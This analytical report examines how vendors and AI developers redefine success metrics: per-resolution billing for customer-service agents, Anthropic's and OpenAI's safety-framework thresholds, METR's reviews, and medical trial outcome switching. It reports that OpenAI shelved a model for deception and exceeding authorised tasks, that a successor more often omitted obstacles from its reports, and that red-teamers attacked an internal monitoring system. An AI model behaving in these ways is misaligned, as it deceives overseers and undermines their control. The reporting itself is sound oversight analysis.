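Customer service provides better evidence. Several vendors sell AI agents that answer customers' questions, and they invoice the business using the agent for each case it resolves. The vendor defines what counts as a resolved case and also counts the cases.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each case that its agent, Fin, resolves. On the current pricing page, a case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Intercom assumes that Fin resolved the case. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. Under this wording, a customer who gives up and telephones instead would still count as a success. According to the page, Intercom also bills for customers who leave in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes them to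 a person.

Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations. In 200 the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 400 the customer stops replying after an answer, and in the other 400 Fin passes the customer to a person.

| What counts as resolved | Cases | Resolution rate | Cost at $0.99 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer confirmed | 200 | 20% | $198 |
| Customer confirmed, or went silent after being helped (half of the silent customers, say) | 400 | 40% | $396 |
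| Customer confirmed or went silent | 600 | 60% | $594 |

Intercom uses the last rule. The middle one measures what the business wants to know, but the business can't tell which silent customers got help without asking them.

In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a user complained that Intercom billed a case as resolved after staff noticed that Fin's answer was wrong and stepped in before the customer could ask for a person. Under the rule on Intercom's pricing page, a case still counts as resolved when a member of staff joins, provided that Fin has given an answer and the customer hasn't asked for more help. Yet the same page describes the resolution rate as the share of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement.

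Intercom has also widened what it charges for. In an earlier help article, *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, Sher promised businesses that they would pay only when Fin resolved a customer's question. Intercom now charges for "outcomes", which include some cases that Fin hands to a person. A handover costs $0.99 if the business put the instruction for it in one of Fin's step-by-step procedures, but is free if the instruction is in the business's general settings.

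This is a documented renegotiation, in which Intercom, a vendor with a stake in the result, changed what counts as a billable success while businesses were using the product. Charging for handovers is arguably fair, since Fin may have done useful work before them. Intercom also limited the damage by giving the new total a new name and leaving the resolution rate alone. In the example, if 100 of the handovers became billable, the cost would rise from $594 to $693 and the resolution rate would stay at 60%.

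Descriptions of the rule don't always match it. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a marketing page from Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, says Fin charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Stripe may have simplified the rule, or Intercom may have had a stricter one when it launched Fin in 2023. In the example, a reader of Stripe's page who saw the 60% resolution rate would think that three times as many customers had confirmed their answers as actually had.

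Rates from different vendors aren't comparable either. SparrowDesk also treats 24 hours of silence as success. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a 72-hour wait, plus a check in which AI judges whether the agent's response was relevant. That is stricter, but a relevant response doesn't always solve the problem. A page about refunds is relevant to someone whose refund hasn't arrived, but it may not help them. AI graders can also be too generous. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

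In May 2024, Zendesk customers in the forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* raised the problem of treating a user's silence as a resolution. One had found cases marked as resolved in which the user had left and the problem was clearly not solved. It is unclear whether Zendesk added the relevance check because of such complaints.

Payment per resolution gives the vendor a much stronger reason to improve its agent than a flat fee does, but also a reason to define "resolved" generously and to make it harder to reach a person. The business has the opposite interest because it pays for each resolution, though the manager who chose the agent may be glad to show colleagues a high resolution rate. The definitions and the complaints are on record, but any claim that someone chose a definition for the money is an inference from these incentives.

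## Do AI developers keep to their own safety thresholds?

Companies that build the most capable AI models set their own safety thresholds in published documents called frontier safety frameworks. A framework commits the company to stated safeguards if one of its models reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise stronger protection against theft for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026.

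Under these frameworks, a developer whose model scores above a safety threshold may have to pay for extra security or delay a release. It therefore has a reason to find that its models are still below the threshold, whereas a lender wants its Gini to be above the pass mark.

### Where judgment enters

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can do the work of a junior researcher. Somebody has to choose a test, perhaps 20 programming tasks, and a pass mark, perhaps 15. While models solve only five tasks, the company can rule out that they have crossed the threshold. Once they solve 19, the test is saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer rule this out. The company can then accept that the model has crossed the threshold or look for other evidence that it hasn't.

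By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff about how much the model helped them. One respondent never directly answered the key question. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, and that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

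In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the policy's 2024 version, one participant explained that the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" would approve or reject each report arguing that a new model was below a threshold. Another objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to deploy. Both officials work for Anthropic, which can also amend the policy.

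### How Anthropic changed its policy

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold if the company had implemented the "ASL-3 Required Safeguards" and a further assessment had confirmed that the model didn't need more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the required safeguards and a commitment to pause as parts of the older policy.

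Anthropic had already narrowed one of those safeguards. The version that took effect on 14 May 2025 no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it had to meet the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic made the larger rewrite in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", which Anthropic separates from its own plans, and adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic (2026) explained that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the rewrite as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. According to the essay, Anthropic argued that blindly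 following that principle would not make the world safer, given the competition.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies, advocated for the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one original goal was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. He now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

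The argument from competition may well be right, but any developer can make it at any time by pointing to the others. A promise with an exception for competition therefore offers little protection when developers are racing each other.

The rewrite changed what Anthropic had to do after a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic also changed how it measured whether AI was dramatically accelerating research. Under its 2024 policy, AI met that standard if Anthropic observed or projected two years' worth of progress in one year. A year's worth of progress meant the average from early 2018 to early 2024, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the July 2026 policy as requiring overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before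 AI contributed much.

If progress had averaged 10 points a year but once ran at 15 for a sustained period, doubling the average would require 20 points a year and doubling the fastest rate would require 30. Other things being equal, the new baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. There is a good argument for the change, since a company shouldn't mistake a return to an earlier fast rate for a speed-up caused by AI. It is still a documented renegotiation under the definition used here.

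The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. So Anthropic last amended this threshold between February and August, when its models were getting close to it. The company issued four versions of its policy in the first 20 months and five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It publishes a dated list of versions, with marked-up comparisons for the small amendments but not for the February rewrite.

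### How OpenAI changed its framework

In its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical risk. It would deploy a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version kept only the "High" and "Critical" levels, which the forecasting essay *AI and Biological Risk* also describes. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

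OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying it would handle persuasion through its other policies. It added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk in the world whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI promised to confirm beforehand that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those conditions would at least leave a record, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

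The two companies' thresholds for AI-accelerated research are also very different. In 2025, one of OpenAI's tests for Critical capability was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If both companies doubled their pace, Anthropic would reach its threshold, but OpenAI would be less than halfway to its own. This doesn't show that either company chose badly, because OpenAI's Critical level is meant to describe a later and more dangerous stage. But two companies with different rules can progress equally fast and both report "no threshold crossed".

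### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

METR conducted an unusually thorough outside check of Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November.

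*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team added that it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend line to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it, and the second rose 1.9 times as fast. Uncertainty in the scores gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including models from other companies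 lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Readers can rework some of this from METR's graph. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay had an AI model redraw the graph with different subsets of models. In dprkay's preferred reading, the Mythos models brought a one-time jump, after which progress ran at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR's data on unreleased models count against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller speed-up fitted well.

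The speed-up also depends on the baseline. dprkay gives the recent trend as 29 index points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the speed-up would be only 1.6 times.

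AI also has to be a plausible cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times the old pace. That falls short of the threshold on a strict reading, which requires AI alone to double progress. Cotra's reading requires total progress to double and AI to be a plausible explanation, so 1.9 is close enough that whether Anthropic met the threshold is debatable.

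### Twelve times faster or twice as fast

Anthropic has published much larger numbers for the effect of AI on its work. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

These figures do not necessarily contradict METR's. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why with a simple model. In it, AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress a year, and computing power still does. For total progress to double to two units a year, better methods would have to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before.

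Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, progress on methods grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine, rising to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Under this rough model, researchers could feel ten times faster while their company progresses only twice as fast.

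| Speed-up | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | Index trend, including other companies' models | METR, reported by Lorica |
| 1.63 | Index trend after a one-time jump | dprkay |
| 1.9 | Index trend at Anthropic | METR, reported by Brinsa |
| 8 | Code shipped per engineer | Anthropic |
| About 10 | Labour needed to double overall progress | Cotra |
| 12 | Staff's impression of their own speed | Staff polls, reported by Brinsa |

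Anthropic would easily have crossed a threshold set at a doubling of code output. It chose instead to measure overall progress, which is more closely related to the danger but much harder to estimate. The likely values of that measure in late 2026 lay both above and below the threshold.

### What the August report left out

In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports.

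METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". This criticism is fair because the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97, which is below the threshold, from 2.03, which is above it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold.

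Anthropic's public wording left out its doubts about which side of the threshold it was on. This affected how readers interpreted the figure but did not change the metric. It is unknown whether Anthropic left out the doubts to avoid the threshold. It also had a competitive reason to keep its internal estimates vague, and it showed METR the fuller version.

Under the policy's "observe or expect" wording, Anthropic could also have met the threshold in August by expecting the speed-up. A company whose best estimate is just below two, and whose models are getting better at research, might be expected to pass two before long. Anthropic could reply that it thought its estimate was probably too high, or that nobody knew when the doubling would come. The rule as Cotra paraphrases it sets no date by which the expected speed-up must arrive, so the company has a lot of room to decide when it expects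 one.

### Met on expectation

Anthropic's wording changed within eight days in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November, it wrote in a filing to the US securities regulator that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). METR published its findings on 5 November, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

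Anthropic's policies already contained that distinction. The July policy allowed for expected progress, and the 2024 policy for projected progress. Acting on expectations is also sensible when the aim is to prepare for a danger before it arrives.

But the grounds Anthropic chose affect how the August report looks. If it had cited observed progress as the reason it crossed the threshold, people would ask whether it had already been past it in August. Citing expected progress raises that question less sharply. Outsiders also can't easily test an expectation, although METR did see Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance.

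Financial incentives may have influenced the wording, but it isn't obvious in which direction. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, the company offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $63 billion in total. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose its risks, but it may also benefit if investors hear that its technology is improving unusually fast. In a risk report, by contrast, crossing the threshold mostly brings obligations. The company therefore had different reasons to be cautious in August and in November, though nothing public shows that these reasons determined what it wrote.

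### Behind the redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration.

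Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The commercial reason is believable, because details of how one laboratory speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But the public still has to trust METR on the stronger part of the case, because it can check only the weaker part. That trust has some basis, since METR kept control of its conclusions and published criticisms that Anthropic can't have welcomed.

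### A low risk, for the wrong reasons

METR had reviewed another part of the August report two weeks earlier. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, or models pursuing the wrong goals, from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic wasn't only looking for reassuring verdicts. But Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so an outsider can't tell how much more risk "low" allows than "very low".

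In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because they were confident in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

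This pass may have been right for July's models, but it is weak evidence that the next ones will pass. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it will rise as they become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology, but they did not change any of their conclusions. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, and after seeing them thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore couldn't examine part of what the review was based on. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

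Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another possible check. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. The Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says it had not done so. METR's reviews did not result from a request by the Trust.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI is a clearer case of a company keeping to a standard when it was inconvenient. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

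OpenAI gave up the release, although it could have redefined the tests, called the results acceptable for a first release, or argued that its competitors' models were no better. This is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a product even when the company has a strong reason to ship it.

This case is less informative about capability thresholds, because alignment tests measure how a model behaves, whereas a threshold in a safety framework usually concerns what it can do. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety standard partly supported the same decision. A model that customers would love but that had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold would be a harder test.

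OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. One would need the pass mark and both models' scores on the same tests to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the same standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Outsiders have examined other parts of OpenAI's safety work. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

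### No loans to go bad

The people who judge safety thresholds are in much the same position as the lenders in Nairobi. Both have a stake in the result and have to interpret noisy figures under commercial pressure, relying partly on colleagues' impressions. Anthropic's staff survey was somewhat like the product lead's sense of a normal default rate in Kenya, in that experienced people gave an honest opinion but nobody could tell how well calibrated it was.

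Written rules make a large difference, though. Anyone can compare Anthropic's 2024 threshold with its 2026 one, whereas in Nairobi there was no earlier pass mark to compare with the product lead's expectations. Because Anthropic's threshold was published, METR could also say publicly that the company might have crossed it in July. The Nairobi lenders had no reviewer like METR to read their private figures and publish a disagreement.

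A lender that calls a bad model good will eventually find out when borrowers don't repay, even if it then argues about the definition of default. AI developers can't rely on the same feedback. A safety threshold is meant to prevent a rare disaster, so a year without one is weak evidence that the company judged the threshold correctly. If a model carried a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be an 82% chance of 20 years without one.

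Smaller failures can also go unnoticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, and revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

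## When is changing a metric justified?

The Hustler Fund's officials, the UK's police chiefs and the physicists who regraded GPT-6 Astra all changed how they judged a result after seeing it. The physicists were right to, because some of their reference solutions were wrong. But almost anyone who changes a metric can offer a reason, and researchers who study organisations disagree about how much suspicion such changes deserve.

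### Why people negotiate over numbers

Passi and Jackson write that numbers don't contain "their own logic of interpretation", so somebody has to supply one. DeepNetwork's project manager complained that when the team told business staff a model was 90% accurate, the staff thought the customers it flagged were 90% certain to leave. But if 10% of customers leave, a model can be 90% accurate without flagging anyone.

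People in different jobs also need different things from a model, and Fujimura's work on alignment suggests that a project stalls if they can't find a result they all accept. The sociologist David Stark argues that their disagreement is also useful. He studied a factory workshop, a new-media firm and a trading room, where professionals judged their work by standards that nobody could convert into a common scale. Beckert (2011), reviewing Stark's book *The Sense of Dissonance*, quotes its thesis that entrepreneurs benefit from "keeping open diverse performance criteria". Staff who use only one measure can easily miss what it leaves out.

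The best argument for allowing changes is that a metric can become wrong even if its definition stays the same. Suppose a lender to salaried workers counts a loan as in default once it is 30 days late, and then starts lending to farmers. Of 100 farmers, 5 never repay and 45 repay two months late, after the harvest. The default rate is 50% with the 30-day cutoff and 5% with a 180-day cutoff. If the lender kept the 30-day cutoff, it might stop lending to farmers, even though 95% of them eventually repay.

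However, not every interpretation is a good one. The lender in this example still has to wait two months for its money, and the 5% figure doesn't reflect that delay. Stark's argument also depends on the standards competing at the same time. At DeepNetwork, the data scientists cared less about accuracy once it turned out to be low, which removed a competing standard. Stark was also writing about firms searching for something new, where nobody knows in advance what success will look like, whereas a lender that told its investors to expect 5% defaults has already defined success.

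### Why people should be held to their numbers

*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Someone is accountable if they have to explain and justify their conduct to others who can question them and pass judgment, and if they may face consequences. A "dead zone" is a part of machine learning, such as its evaluation metrics or institutional norms, that resists this kind of scrutiny.

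Kou and colleagues are mainly concerned with researchers who claim that their methods will benefit society but aren't held accountable when the benefits don't appear. They don't discuss metrics that change after deployment, but their argument also applies to them. If a lender can redefine default after its loans go bad, a regulator can still question the lender but has no fixed standard for judging its answers.

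If people can revise a metric freely, they can always avoid recording a failure. Suppose a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developers can try ten independent definitions of success and keep any that it passes, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real definitions overlap, so trying ten would raise the chance by less, but the developers can always invent more.

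Some sciences guard against this by accepting a result only if it passes a statistical test at a level fixed beforehand. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Theodore Porter (1996) compares such rules to tax law. If the government merely asked people to contribute their fair share, they would plead hardship or point to the other good they do. Researchers make similar excuses. *Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012) gives the example of a therapist whose trial finds no effect and who then wants to exclude the patients who lost their jobs or had unhappy love affairs.

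But fixed measures are easy to manipulate too, and Porter's history of nineteenth-century asylums has many examples. American asylums competed on their cure rates, which in Massachusetts briefly rose above 90% for new patients. By the end of the century, the rates at some of the largest asylums were below 20%. Pliny Earle, of the Northampton asylum in Massachusetts, investigated in 1877 and found that the superintendent with the best early results had divided cures by discharges and left out the patients who died. If an asylum discharges 40 patients as cured and 10 as not cured, and another 15 die, that method gives a cure rate of 80%, compared with 62% when the deaths are counted.

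Earle also found that very few asylums had corrected their figures for relapses. One patient at an asylum he used to run had been admitted 59 times in 29 years and discharged as recovered 46 times, a cure rate of 78%.

Enforcing a measure strictly can also do harm. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that audits impose their own values and often have "unintended and dysfunctional consequences" for the organisations under audit. Staff may start working to meet the measure and forget its purpose. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, is more favourable to auditing, and argues that accounting for a value can also make it visible and give people a way to act on it. Kou and colleagues don't want to keep today's metrics fixed, because they think machine learning researchers already rely too much on benchmark scores.

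Strict rules leave less room for expertise. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that a company's figures could mislead investors unless a professional interpreted them. They largely lost, because regulators didn't trust them with that much discretion. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's work in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that high-energy physicists rely heavily on their personal judgment of one another. That can work in a small field whose members know each other's work, but someone whose photograph is in a police database can't assess the police in the same way.

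Anyone who accepts both arguments should allow metrics to change, but only in ways that still let people tell when the system has failed. This is possible even in a company that negotiates constantly. DeepNetwork's director of data science wanted a pilot test of the car-loan model and said that if it didn't work, "I am also perfectly okay to call it a failure". The business team refused the pilot, so the director's commitment was never tested.

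### Five tests

A change of metric is easier to justify when the reason for it is independent of the result, meaning that someone who hadn't seen the result could have given the same reason and checked it. The technology chief at DeepNetwork's subsidiary wanted the customer model to catch everyone who might leave, and planned to make it more precise later. A switch from recall to precision would have been easy to defend, because the chief had explained it before the model was in use. The claim that a definition "no longer fits" is much less convincing if the only evidence is a bad result.

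**Would the same people have made the change if the result had been good?** Even a valid correction can bias a score if the developer looks for errors only in the results it dislikes. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the grader rejects 5 correct answers and accepts 5 incorrect ones. The mistakes cancel out, and the score is 60. If the developer rechecks only the rejected answers, it finds 5 mistakes and raises the score to 65. Each correction is justified, but the new score is 5 points too high. To avoid this, the developer has to recheck a sample of the accepted answers as well.

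**Do readers get both the old and the new figure?** Publishing both lets readers judge the change, though it doesn't justify the change. It also makes an honest change easier to defend. The lender to farmers could report that 50% of its loans were 30 days late and 5% were 180 days late, so readers wouldn't have to trust its choice of definition.

**Did someone without a stake approve it?** Around 1940, two US government agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control would decide which agency got the project. But each agency calculated benefits its own way, and their methods gave contradictory answers. According to Porter, they fought in public for more than a decade. The government eventually moved towards uniform methods and brought in academic economists to help apply them.

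If nobody neutral is available, an opponent can do some of the checking. Electricity companies and railways objected to public dams and canals that competed with them, and their questions at congressional hearings forced the army's engineers to explain their assumptions. The companies also had a stake in the outcome, but it gave them a reason to look for errors that the engineers did not want to find.

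**Who bears the added errors?** Most changes to a threshold reduce one kind of error and increase another, and the people who choose the threshold may not be harmed by either. Kou and colleagues point out that a few extra misclassifications can barely change a model's score and still devastate the people affected. They mention Robert Williams, whom US police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. A change deserves more scrutiny when the people who benefit from it can shift the harm to others who had no say.

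The importance of each test depends on the kind of change, so the tests can't be added up into a score. The first two matter most when a change corrects a factual mistake, because evidence can settle whether the old figure was wrong. If a change instead alters what counts as success, evidence may not settle whether it is justified, and more depends on who approved it and who is worse off because of it.

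### Three cases

Officials defend the Hustler Fund's defaults by saying that the Fund exists to widen access to credit. The Fund had that goal before anyone defaulted, so the reason passes the first test. It probably fails the second, because officials still cite repayment when they have a favourable figure. Taxpayers bear the losses, and there is no sign that anyone independent approved the change of emphasis. If officials want to claim success in widening access, they need a measure that the Fund could fail, such as the share of its borrowers who couldn't get a loan elsewhere.

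The police chiefs did worse on these tests. The council that lowered the match threshold represents the police, who wanted the leads, and the public learned of the change from journalists over a year later. The added errors affected people whom the software wrongly suggested as suspects. The tests show that the police made the decision badly, but they don't show which threshold the police should have chosen.

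Correcting the physics solutions easily passes the tests for a justified change, and the experts who agreed to the corrections had to admit their own mistakes. The physicists could have done better on the third test by publishing the score from before the corrections.

### Where the tests give no clear verdict

The second test can be misleading when the change is an operating decision. Police should adjust a threshold if it produces bad results, just as a doctor should adjust a dose. They would have left it alone if the results had been good, but that is no reason to criticize them. The test applies to how they judge the threshold, so the council should have to explain why, within a month, lost leads came to matter more than bias.

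The tests also can't settle disagreements about values. Suppose a state lender can reach 1,000 more people whom banks exclude, and 300 of them will default. Even if an independent reviewer checks both numbers and the lender publishes them, reasonable people will still disagree about whether the loans are worth the cost. At most, the tests can ensure that someone with the authority to spend public money makes that choice openly.

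A change is hardest to judge when people give a sound reason for it only after a disappointing result. Anthropic has a good argument for its new baseline for AI-accelerated research, but it adopted the baseline as its models approached the old threshold. Similarly, after cure rates at Massachusetts asylums began to fall, officials complained that judges were sending them people already close to death. A poorhouse that transferred a dying person could record a discharge, and the asylum then had to record the death. Porter writes that the asylums' only hope was to stop counting such people as their patients.

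They had a point, because these deaths were no evidence of bad treatment. But the same argument would have applied when the rates were high. The fairest solution is to apply the new rule to the earlier years too. Suppose an asylum cured 60 of 100 patients in its early days, when 5 arrived dying, and 40 of 100 later, when 20 did:

| | Early cure rate | Later cure rate | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
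| Old rule for both periods | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| New rule for the later period only | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| New rule for both periods | 63% | 50% | 13 points |

The dying patients account for about a third of the fall, so the officials would be wrong to blame them for half of it. But this calculation is possible only if the asylum recorded which patients were dying when they arrived, even in years when it had no reason to complain about them.

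## What records let an auditor see that a metric has changed?

An auditor can tell that a metric has changed only by comparing it with an earlier version, so someone has to keep a record of that version. Medical trials have the same problem. A trial may measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital, and researchers who choose among them after seeing the results can usually find one that improved.

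Medicine's remedy is pre-specification, which means writing down the metric, threshold and analysis before anyone knows the results. Before a trial starts, researchers enter its outcomes in a public registry, which dates the entry. They name one or more primary outcomes, which are the main test of the treatment, and usually several secondary ones. The law requires registration in the US and many other places. The CONSORT guidelines, which 585 medical journals endorse, let researchers change an outcome after the trial has started if they declare and explain the change in the published report.

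### What COMPare found

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers followed this rule in all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol (a detailed plan) dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if there wasn't one. They searched the published report for each planned outcome and for any new ones. If the report declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

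In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the report contained undeclared discrepancies. Only 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones appeared as planned. The reports also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without identifying them as new.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol from before the start | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Correction letters published |
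| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 86% | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| JAMA | 13 | 54% | 82% | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 13% | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 0% | 44% | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 0% | 25% | 2 of 2 |

The journals with more public protocols also reported more primary outcomes correctly. Researchers may be more careful when readers can see the plan. But the comparison covers only five journals, and the BMJ's 25% is one outcome out of four. Registry entries may also be vaguer than protocols, which would make trials without a protocol appear to have more discrepancies.

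An undeclared change isn't necessarily biased, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge anyone's motives. They cite an earlier review in which switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. They also declared two outcomes that they had added at the end of their own study.

### What editors and researchers objected to

The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Editors at the Annals wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong", and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but researchers can change outcomes and still follow CONSORT if they declare the changes.

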